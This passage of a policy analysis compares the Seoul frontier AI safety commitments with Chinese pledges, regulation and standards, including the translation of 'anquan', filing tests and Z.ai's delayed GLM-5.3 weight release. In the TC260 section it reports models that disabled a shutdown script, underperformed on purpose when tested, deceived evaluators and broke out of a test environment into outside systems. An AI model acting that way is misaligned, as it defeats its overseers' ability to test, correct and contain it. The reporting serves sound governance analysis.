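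The reply is somewhat persuasive about parts of the index. For instance, one indicator concerns how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning (further training that can remove them), and a developer has much less control over fine-tuning once its model is on other people's computers. Open release could also help explain the pattern across countries, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are known for open-weight models too.

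Releasing open-weight models is a poor reason for having no framework. A company can assess a model before releasing its weights, and the decision deserves more care because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. G42's framework places models with no significant security risks in its lowest security level, where open-source release is possible, and requires tighter protection for more dangerous models. Meta also published a framework while it was releasing open-weight models.

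Mistral also doesn't fit any simple theory about law. It is based in the European Union, which regulates these models more directly than most places, but it has published no framework, while OpenAI wrote one partly to satisfy European rules. The laws that apply to a company depend on where it sells as well as where it is based.

A company's country explains the differences best in China's case. None of the five Chinese companies in these comparisons had published a framework when METR or the institute last checked, whether or not they had signed at Seoul. A lack of resources is unlikely to explain all five cases, because Alibaba is a large company. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to government guidance, which its reviewers call "complete passivity". A Chinese company might answer that it gives its safety information to a regulator instead of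 the public. On this evidence, whether a company is Chinese helps predict whether it will publish a framework, but a company's nationality is much less useful for predicting what a published framework will contain.

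## Does the promise change when it is put into Chinese, Arabic or French?

Language may partly explain why Chinese companies have responded to the Seoul commitments so differently from American ones. The commitments are in English, and Chinese ordinarily uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Someone in Beijing who hears that Zhipu signed a pledge about *anquan* may picture something quite different from what the drafters meant. Chinese companies have also signed a similar pledge of their own, which exists in both languages, so readers can compare the wording.

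### How people describe the Seoul text at home

The UK government's publication page for the Seoul commitments offers no translations, and there doesn't appear to be an official Chinese version elsewhere. Another publisher, such as the South Korean government, may have issued an Arabic, French or Korean version. But the British government published the English text with the companies' names on it, so a loose translation could change what people in a company's home country think it promised without changing the promise itself.

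One Chinese summary appears in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on governing AI risk by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. According to the report, the companies promised to set "risk thresholds" (风险阈值) and to pause (暂停) development and deployment when the risk is too great. "Pause" is a fair summary of the promise in commitment IV not to develop or deploy a model "at all". It sounds milder, but the English promise also stops applying once a company finds mitigations that work. "Too great" is looser, because it leaves open who judges the risk, while the English text ties the halt to the company's own thresholds.

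CAICT titles the Seoul commitments 前沿人工智能安全承诺 in Chinese. The domestic pledge of December 2024 is titled 人工智能安全承诺, the same phrase without 前沿 ("frontier"). A Chinese company that mentions its "AI safety commitments" could therefore mean either document.

At a Beijing conference in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, Zhipu's chief executive highlighted the company's participation in the Seoul commitments, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. In Zhipu's first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), written for the Hong Kong stock exchange, the ethics section cites China's ethical norms for AI and its rules for generative AI services but does not mention Seoul.

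The same report contains "red lines" on what people may do with Zhipu's technology. For example, the company forbids its use in lethal autonomous weapons or in surveillance that infringes on citizens' privacy. These red lines are not a substitute for a threshold under the Seoul commitments, which would normally concern how dangerous the model itself has become.

There is much less to compare in French and Arabic. French has a milder version of the same translation problem, since *sécurité* often covers both "safety" and "security". France's counterpart to the British AI Safety Institute, for instance, is called the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. But this doesn't show how Mistral understands its promise, and the objection Mistral gave to Axios concerned open-weight models, not wording. G42 published its safety framework in English and built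 it with METR and SaferAI, so translation into Arabic probably had little influence on its content.

### Safety, security or both

Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both road safety and national security. In English-language debates about AI, "safety" usually means preventing a model from causing harm, while "security" usually means protecting a system from attackers or a country from its enemies. A translator putting *anquan* into English has to pick one of these words or use both.

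China's official translations of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", have been inconsistent. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*. The official English version used "safety", as Concordia AI points out, although translations of some earlier documents used "security". The Chinese word had not narrowed in meaning, and the committee placed the subject alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Foreign readers could still take the English wording as a sign that China had moved towards the Western idea of AI safety.

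CAICT's report uses *anquan* broadly. It divides AI *anquan* into problems inside the system, such as poisoned training data, stolen model weights and loss of control, and problems that arise from the system's use. The second group includes privacy leaks, fraud, "political security", energy use, the misuse of AI for nuclear or biological weapons, and job losses, which few English speakers would describe as a matter of either safety or security.

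The English versions of the Chinese commitments went through a similar shift. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), which the same ministry guides, issued the first version in December 2024 with seventeen signatories. Thirteen of them were Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, SenseTime, iFlytek, 360, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company and ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine. The other four are harder to recognise in the archived English copy, where DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and Zhipu as "Zhipu Huazhang". All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments also signed this version.

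CAICT led the release of an expanded version in Shanghai in July 2025. The journalist 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reprinted it in full in both languages for the Chinese news site IT Home. The English changed as follows:

| Subject | December 2024 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "Safety Commitments" | "Security and Safety Commitments Framework" |
| Staff | "safety teams" | "security and safety teams" |
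| Limits on risk | "safety risk baselines" | "security and safety risk baselines" |
| Open-source releases | "safety measures" | "security and safety measures" |
| Work inside the company | "safety governance" | "safety, security and governance" |

The Chinese titles of both versions use the single word *anquan*, as does the 2025 Chinese text at every point in the table. The translators probably settled on a fuller English rendering of that word, though an English reader comparing the two versions might think the companies had added promises about security. In the last row the translators went a little further, because 安全治理 means the governance of *anquan*, and the new English makes governance a separate subject.

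The English name of the organisation behind the 2025 version, the China AI Safety and Development Association, also differs from its Chinese name, which puts "development" before "safety" and ends in "research network". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that "research network" is the better description, because the organisation is a coalition of existing institutions. The article also judges that frontier safety comes second to development and economic growth in Chinese policy. The word order of the Chinese name is consistent with that view, but is weak evidence for it by itself.

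### The 2025 text in two languages

Some differences between the Chinese and English versions of the 2025 text only change who the companies appear to be addressing, but others change what the companies have to do.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 获得社会信任 | gaining society's trust | "gaining the trust of the international community" | Audience |
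| 社会各界监督 | supervision by all sectors of society | "oversight of all stakeholders" | Audience |
| 非法输出 | unlawful output | "unauthorized outputs" | Duty |
| 公开披露 | publicly disclose | "Provide clear information" | Duty |
| 符合实际需求 | suited to actual needs | "realistic" | Duty, slightly |
| 促进 | promote | "ensure" | Strength of the promise |

In the introduction, the Chinese text says that self-discipline wins the trust of society, while the English text refers to trust abroad. The December 2024 English version already used "the global community", so the 2025 translators were following precedent. The difference does not change what a company has to do.

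"All stakeholders" is a slightly odd translation of the Chinese phrase for "all sectors of society", because Chinese has its own term for stakeholders (利益攸关方), which the drafters used later in the same document. The English version uses "stakeholders" for both. A journalist or an ordinary citizen clearly belongs to "all sectors of society" but might not count as a stakeholder in a particular company. The difference has little practical effect, though, because neither version gives anyone a right to see documents or a procedure for complaints.

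The change from "unlawful" to "unauthorized" matters more. The clause covers trade secrets, private information and material that users upload. Suppose a user uploads unpublished recipes and the model repeats them to a stranger. Nobody authorised this, so it breaks the English promise, but it breaks the Chinese one only if a law forbids it. In practice the gap is narrower, since the companies also promise in both languages that only authorised people can access such material. But what "unlawful" requires still depends on the country, as it does with "home governments" in the Seoul text.

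The Chinese version is stricter about disclosure. In it, companies promise to disclose publicly what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are, while in the English version they promise only "clear information" on these points. A developer that gave this information only to paying customers would break the Chinese promise but not the English one, although both versions separately require it to inform the public about risks.

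The English is stronger elsewhere. In English, the companies "will ensure" that AI use "always remains people-centered", while in Chinese they will promote this, which commits them to an effort but not to the result. The English also has companies "rigorously test" models before release, while the Chinese has no such adverb. But the Chinese may be stronger on the risk baseline, because one "suited to actual needs" should reflect the risks a company faces, while the "realistic" baseline in the English might just be one that is easy to meet.

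The translators therefore did not consistently make the pledge look tougher or softer to foreigners. The document has no clause on which language prevails, so a company facing a complaint about disclosure could cite the English version. The Chinese version would be the more natural standard for anyone checking a Chinese company's conduct in China.

### How close are the Chinese commitments to Seoul?

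The larger differences appear when both pledges are in English. Using AGORA's copy of the Seoul text and the 2025 version of the Chinese one, the main provisions compare like this:

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models generally, with extra tests for large ones |
| Responsible staff | Roles, responsibilities and resources | A named leader and specialist teams |
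| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before a model's release or update |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Risk baselines" |
| Risk above the limit | No development or deployment if mitigation fails | No specific consequence |
| Transparency | How the company carries out its commitments, with exceptions for secrets | Governance measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
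| Information security | Includes controls on unreleased model weights | Detailed on data and infrastructure, without naming weights |
| Open-source releases | No provision | Appropriate protective measures |
| Role of government | Advice on thresholds, access to withheld details | No provision |
| Deadline | Framework due by the February 2025 summit | None |

The Seoul signatories and the Chinese companies both promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, put people in charge of managing that risk, and test models before release. Some of their wording is nearly the same. Seoul signatories affirm that they will report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the Chinese companies promise information on "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations".

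But much of the overlap, including red-teaming and capability reporting, comes from the Seoul text's list of good practices, not its numbered commitments. The Chinese pledge has no real counterpart to the parts that make a company set a risk limit in advance and stop if the risk exceeds it.

In the Chinese pledge, the closest term to "thresholds" is "risk baselines" (安全风险基线). A baseline is a reference level, and the companies don't define it further, so one might treat it as a maximum acceptable risk and another as a minimum score on a set of tests. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories should explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to crossing a threshold. A Chinese signatory could set a baseline privately and release a model that falls short of it without clearly breaking the pledge.

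A lack of vocabulary can't explain this omission. CAICT, which led the work on the Chinese commitments, already had a Chinese term for "risk thresholds". Its report, published in the same month that the companies signed their pledge, also advises companies to prioritise avoiding a serious risk that they can't quickly reduce, by delaying or cancelling deployment. After taking precautions, they should compare the remaining risk with the level they consider acceptable before deciding whether to deploy. This advice is fairly close to commitment IV, although it covers only deployment, so the pledge's drafters left out an idea that was available to them.

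Singer suggests an economic reason. China's government wanted companies to see that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on its technology sector, and firm red lines could have looked too restrictive. That is plausible, but the wording would also make sense if the drafters thought a promise to halt was unnecessary because a regulator already decides whether public services can launch.

Companies that sign the Chinese pledge promise more in some respects. Even a company far behind the frontier has to test its models, while under the Seoul commitments it might have no model to assess. The Chinese companies also promise more on data and infrastructure, including detecting poisoned training data and running regular penetration tests, in which staff attack their own systems. The provision on open-source releases is also useful because many leading Chinese developers publish their models'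 weights.

The 2025 revision brought the pledge closer to the Seoul text by adding a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, and a seventh commitment on international cooperation. But it also moved the pledge away from that text by dropping the first version's references to research into "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and into bias and discrimination. The revised commitment still covers frontier risks in general, which could include loss of control, but misuse is the only risk it specifies.

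It is also less clear who made the revised promise. In 2024, the "we" launching the pledge referred to the companies listed below it. In 2025, it referred to the members of the research network, and the text published in July has no list of companies. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. That doesn't mean DeepSeek had withdrawn, because research institutions presented the new text and CAICT planned to work with signatory companies on carrying it out, according to 汪.

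### Singer and Colville

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the December 2024 pledge shows a "surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. But Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks the two sides use the same words to mean different things.

Besides pointing to similar phrases, Singer argues that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's own language, before joining the international effort. For instance, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. He also thinks the Alliance's pledges can foreshadow law. The Alliance's working groups helped create an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and the groups' recommendations later formed a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

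Singer wrote in January 2025 that the domestic pledge could lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments. According to MLex, MiniMax and 01.AI signed ten days later. This supports his view, at least on signatures. He also hoped that Chinese companies would publish safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts, but neither company had done so by the end of 2025.

Colville looks at how the Chinese state defines *anquan*. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to a Chinese standard on generative AI that puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. He argues that because the standard also calls for red-teaming, a Chinese company that promises to red-team its models may largely be promising to check that their output is politically acceptable.

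Colville and his colleagues also asked models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models offered none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives.

These answers are good evidence that political control is part of *anquan* in practice. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a company can train a model both to avoid talking about Uyghurs and to refuse help with a biological weapon. To show that Chinese companies neglect testing for catastrophic risk, Colville would need evidence about that testing. His point about the standard is stronger, although a company can help write a standard without adopting it as its whole idea of safety.

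Zhipu's account of its work partly supports each side. Zhipu says its staff use a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms to control what models produce, and that its rules for labelling training data follow core socialist values. This is close to Colville's description. But Zhipu also describes filters meant to prevent its technology from being used in cyberattacks, which an American developer would recognise as safety work.

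The Alliance's testing programme has a similar mix. Concordia AI found that the programme's safety benchmarks mostly covered ordinary content concerns, but included a few questions more relevant to frontier risks, such as those about hazardous chemicals or whether a model showed hostility to humanity.

Singer is right that the wording of the two pledges overlaps, probably because the Chinese drafters borrowed from Seoul. Colville is right that a Chinese promise about *anquan* covers political content that few people at Seoul would have called AI safety. Both claims can be true because *anquan* is broad enough to include the risks discussed at Seoul and much else. Singer and Colville disagree about priorities, but the Chinese text mentions red-teaming without specifying the questions, so readers can't tell how much of the effort goes to biology and how much to Taiwan. The wording does contradict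 a strong version of Singer's view on one point, because the Chinese companies did not make the promise to stop. Singer concedes this when he describes red lines as the focus of the Seoul text and not of the Chinese one.

China's leaders have since moved closer to the international vocabulary. In July 2026 Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" (失控) about AI for the first known time, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*. He also divided AI risks into "inherent" and "secondary", the same Chinese terms CAICT used in December 2024. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change in China's attitude to safety.

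Arcesati is more cautious, because the related word "controllability" (可控) has long had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology. She doesn't think the speech makes clear whether Xi shares the international AI safety community's worry that a model could pursue goals its developers never intended. A Chinese company could follow his lead by testing whether its models evade human control, or by preventing them from producing output that embarrasses the Party.

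## What does a safety promise add to Chinese regulation?

A Chinese developer has to satisfy a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, whether or not it has signed a pledge. The Seoul commitments therefore change what Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) does only where they require something the regulator doesn't. They add very little on everyday content but quite a lot on severe risks, because Chinese officials have so far dealt with those risks mainly through voluntary guidance.

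### From self-assessment to filing

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August and apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A provider must train on lawfully obtained data and keep prohibited content out of its output. If such content appears anyway, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report it. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and they can order a provider to suspend its service.

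A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any general chatbot, also needs a filing. The company assesses its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national office for a final decision. A company can't lawfully launch such a service until the filing is complete, so filing works much like a licence, although the Chinese term, *bei'an* (备案), suggests only putting something on record.

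The company has little choice about what to test for. It works from a national standard, GB/T 45654, which covers the basic security of generative AI services and has been in force since 1 November 2025. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, developed it from a February 2024 technical document. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would struggle to get through filing.

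The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group contains eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. The first is inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and the others include separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The remaining groups cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, seven violations of people's rights such as privacy, and two kinds of unreliable answer in sensitive fields like medicine.

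To test a model, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and refreshes them every month. Under the 2024 document, it then asks the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set, made up of questions it shouldn't answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, made up of questions it should answer. The third set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

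The 2024 document also requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), at least 400 of them about core socialist values. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

These tests support Colville's point that red-teaming in China can mean checking for political content. A tester in Beijing might ask for a fable about a foolish emperor and record a failure if the emperor is recognisably a living leader, while a tester in San Francisco might disguise a request for nerve agent instructions as fiction. Both could truthfully report that they had red-teamed the model. But the Seoul signatories affirmed red-teaming for severe and novel threats, which describes the nerve agent test much better than the fable test.

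The pass marks also differ from thresholds under the Seoul commitments because they measure how often a model gives a bad answer, while the thresholds concern how much harm it could do. Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests for help making a biological weapon but gives working instructions once. It would easily pass a test that requires 95% refusals, but it might well be too dangerous to release.

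TC260 could have added emerging frontier risks when it turned its document into a national standard. But Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the final versions of the first national standards on AI security, like the drafts, focused on current harms rather than those risks.

The Seoul commitments therefore overlap with Chinese regulation to different degrees:

| Seoul commitment | What a public service in China must already do | What the promise adds |
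| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Assess risks | Assess its security before launch, mainly for content | Severe risks, at every stage of a model's life |
| II. Set thresholds | Reach pass marks on test questions | A level of severe risk that the company considers intolerable |
| III. Mitigate | Filter prompts, remove unlawful content, correct the model | A plan for keeping severe risks below the thresholds |
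| IV. Hold back | Wait for approval before launching | A halt to development as well as deployment |
| VII. Be transparent | Give its assessment to the regulator | An explanation to the public |

The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it only internally without needing a filing. Under commitment IV, it would still have promised to stop if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

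It is less clear how the rules apply to open-weight models. A company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's model needs its own approval, but publishing the weights for others to download may not count as a "service". Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, think China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread, according to AI Safety in China's spring 2026 summary of their paper. They propose a permanent centre to do both, with stricter treatment for highly capable models that could pose serious threats if misused. Z.ai publishes its weights, so a promise to hold back a model could matter more for its open releases than for any other part of its business.

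### Severe risks enter the guidance

The Chinese standards committee TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version has covered catastrophic risk in more detail than the last.

| Version | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons | AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, as an extreme scenario |
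| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | Chemical, biological, nuclear and missile weapons, with a proposal to remove sensitive training data | Final decisions for humans, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | AI that people use to build and spread autonomous cyberweapons | Models that deceive testers, hide abilities, resist shutdown or speed up their own improvement |

TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, such as a way to restore an earlier version of the model if an update goes wrong.

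Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the treatment of weapons in version 2.0 is perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge. They are less impressed with version 2.0's answer to the risks of open models, which is only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

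Both earlier versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* already covered loss of control, although Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that version 3.0 "explicitly adds loss of control risks". Version 3.0 (TC260, 2026) describes these risks more concretely and lists behaviour that AI safety researchers outside China would recognise. Models may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive the people evaluating them or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test.

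The same passage describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name a company, but the description fits the recent incident in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The introduction also calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI and progress could become too fast for humans to control.

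In version 3.0, TC260 also acknowledges that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open-weight models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders find it hard to check safeguards that the developer designs alone.

The older, broader meaning of *anquan* persists in TC260's list of risks to AI *anquan*, which includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), but also asks for timely action against risks to human survival. On catastrophic risk in general, it proposes to "study" commonly accepted norms rather than adopt them.

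None of this is binding. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), but TC260 published the result as a framework, without the legal status of the Interim Measures. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is "not mandatory", but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

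Guidance of this kind can quickly lead to formal standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were final and in effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

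The parts on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, have moved more slowly than those on labelling generated content. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, whose chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But AI Safety in China reported that the priorities TC260 published the following month included safety for AI agents, guardrails and the protection of personal information, and did not mention thresholds for catastrophic risk.

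Chinese law may eventually require more of developers. The AI provision in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for them, according to AI Safety in China. In 2026, however, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law that would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Thorbecke reports that officials have since announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. If that law includes the scholars' proposal, the Seoul commitments will add less to Chinese regulation than they do now.

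### A Chinese framework with red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has already published something close to what the Seoul signatories promised. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI and released in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a risk is intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with ordinary precautions. Between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and tighter access controls. Beyond a red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

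This closely matches commitments II and IV. The testing is similar too. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory evaluated Chinese and foreign models with Inspect, a software tool from the British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed Chinese and Western evaluators converging on the risks they study and the methods they use.

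But neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI signed the Seoul commitments, so their framework can't fulfil Z.ai's promise, just as Anthropic's framework couldn't fulfil Mistral's. Z.ai would have to adopt it publicly or write its own. The framework does show that Chinese organisations can publish thresholds and a rule for stopping without breaking Chinese law, so Z.ai can't use the law as an excuse for not publishing them.

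It could also influence the law, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group. He is in a good position to turn red lines into a national standard, but the group's first priorities suggest that he has either not tried yet or not persuaded his colleagues.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, although it had published no threshold for doing so. It said it would release them two weeks later, after testing and strengthening its safeguards. According to Axios, the company said the model had become very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, Z.ai set up tiered access so that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

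Z.ai had trained the model for this by having it practise cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that it considered over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

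Whether the delay honoured commitment IV depends partly on whether the commitment applied to GLM-5.3. It would be odd to exempt a model from a safety pledge for its weaker general knowledge when it leads the field in finding security flaws. But Z.ai could argue that the commitment didn't apply, because the Seoul text covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and GLM-5.3 was clearly in that class only for hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts it behind older Grok and Claude Opus models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and behind Fable 5 on Z.ai's own coding benchmark.

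If the commitment did apply, the main difficulty is the missing threshold. Z.ai had published no safety framework when reviewers last checked in June, so outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold or came close to one. Using another company's threshold doesn't settle this, because companies' thresholds differ. GLM-5.3 plausibly meets OpenAI's, which requires only a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm. It is harder to argue that GLM-5.3 meets Meta's, which requires a model to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, because two American models were better at writing exploits.

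Z.ai also chose the length of the delay in advance. TechNode reported the two-week date at launch, before the extra evaluation was complete. A company applying commitment IV would release the weights once the risk was acceptable, however long that took. Z.ai may have been willing to wait longer if the tests went badly, but it doesn't seem to have promised this.

It is also unclear what two weeks could achieve. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled attacker could train the refusals away, as TC260 warned a few weeks later. The delay probably did more good by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai's partners could use the model to find flaws before attackers had it, and the company offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face had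 already used the previous model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the breach by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models hindered the work.

Z.ai still deserves credit for acting in the spirit of the Seoul commitments. It assessed a severe risk before releasing the weights, told the public about it and accepted a short commercial delay. The decision appears to have been the company's own, since the filing rules are mainly about content and the reports of the delay do not mention an order from the regulator. Z.ai later released the weights in stages after security reviews, according to Thorbecke.

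But the Seoul commitments may have had little to do with it. Thorbecke's column also describes similar steps by Chinese companies that never signed the commitments. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Tencent published independent evaluations of frontier risks in its latest model. All of these companies faced much the same pressures, including more capable models and a growing debate about safety at home. The Trump administration also appeared to be considering rules for open models, which gave companies that publish weights another reason to look careful.

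The delay is therefore consistent with commitment IV but isn't evidence that Z.ai kept it. Without a published threshold, nobody could have shown that Z.ai had broken its promise to stop, even if it had released the weights on the first day. Z.ai more clearly failed commitment II, under which it was supposed to publish the threshold.

### Can a company keep its promise by obeying the state?

A Chinese company might reply that publishing a threshold is a Western way to manage risk, and that it manages risk by following a demanding regulator. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, reviewers saw that kind of deference as passivity. But in the previous edition, seven months earlier, the institute reported that its reviewers had "noted and commended" several practices that Chinese companies follow because regulation requires them. The rules it mentioned included content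 labelling and incident reporting. The two judgements are compatible, since a company can deserve credit for following the rules and criticism for doing nothing beyond them.

One argument for deferring to a regulator is that it can restrain competitors too. Anthropic softened its promise to delay because it feared that careless competitors would carry on. A regulator can remove much of that problem within its own country. If the Cyberspace Administration decided that models able to design a pathogen must not be released publicly, it could apply this rule to Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba on the same day. None of them would lose ground to the others by obeying, though they could still lose ground to American companies.

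A company also can't rewrite its regulator's rules the way Anthropic rewrote its own policy, so Z.ai can't drop the filing requirement on its own. If commitment IV is meant to ensure that somebody holds back a dangerous model, an outside authority that can refuse approval could do that better than a company's promise.

All this depends on whether the authority checks for the danger in question. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the best recent evidence that it mostly does not. Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to people in the industry and close to the regulators around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He concluded that most leading Chinese labs treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a priority in their own research. He says the authorities still focus on information security and political content, and pay comparatively little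 attention to weapons of mass destruction.

A company that treats safety as compliance will be about as safe as the rules require. If the rules mostly concern political content, following them will produce models that give very cautious answers about Taiwan, but it won't by itself lead the company to test whether its models would help someone make nerve agents. Compliance addresses the risks that the regulator examines, and the Seoul commitments were mainly about other risks.

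Graylin's evidence comes largely from private conversations with people he doesn't name, and some of what they told him served their own interests. Several argued that American chip controls make AI less safe by leaving Chinese labs with too little computing power for testing. That may be true, but the labs would want the chips anyway. The conversations also took place before GLM-5.3 and the other cautious releases of the autumn, whose caution is hard to explain as compliance if no rule required it.

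The regulators may be changing as well. In September 2026, about two months after the conference, AI Safety in China (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Thorbecke suggests a motive that has little to do with foreign opinion: a government so concerned with control has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten the Party's power. If these concerns reach the filing tests, companies that now do only what the regulator requires would have to test for catastrophic risks too. That could quite suddenly bring about testing that the Seoul commitments have not.

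Even then, a filing would not meet commitments II and VII, under which a company sets out its thresholds and explains to the public how it carries out its promises. A regulator might know how dangerous a model is and have good reasons for approving or rejecting it, but people outside China who download the weights would not learn those reasons.

The authorities have also shown little interest in halting development, the part of commitment IV that goes furthest beyond the filing system. In September 2026, when the chief executive of Anthropic and other American AI leaders called for slower progress at the frontier, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A Chinese company that leaves the decision to stop to its government may therefore never be told to stop, however dangerous its models become.

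## What does the promise mean for state-linked companies in the Gulf?

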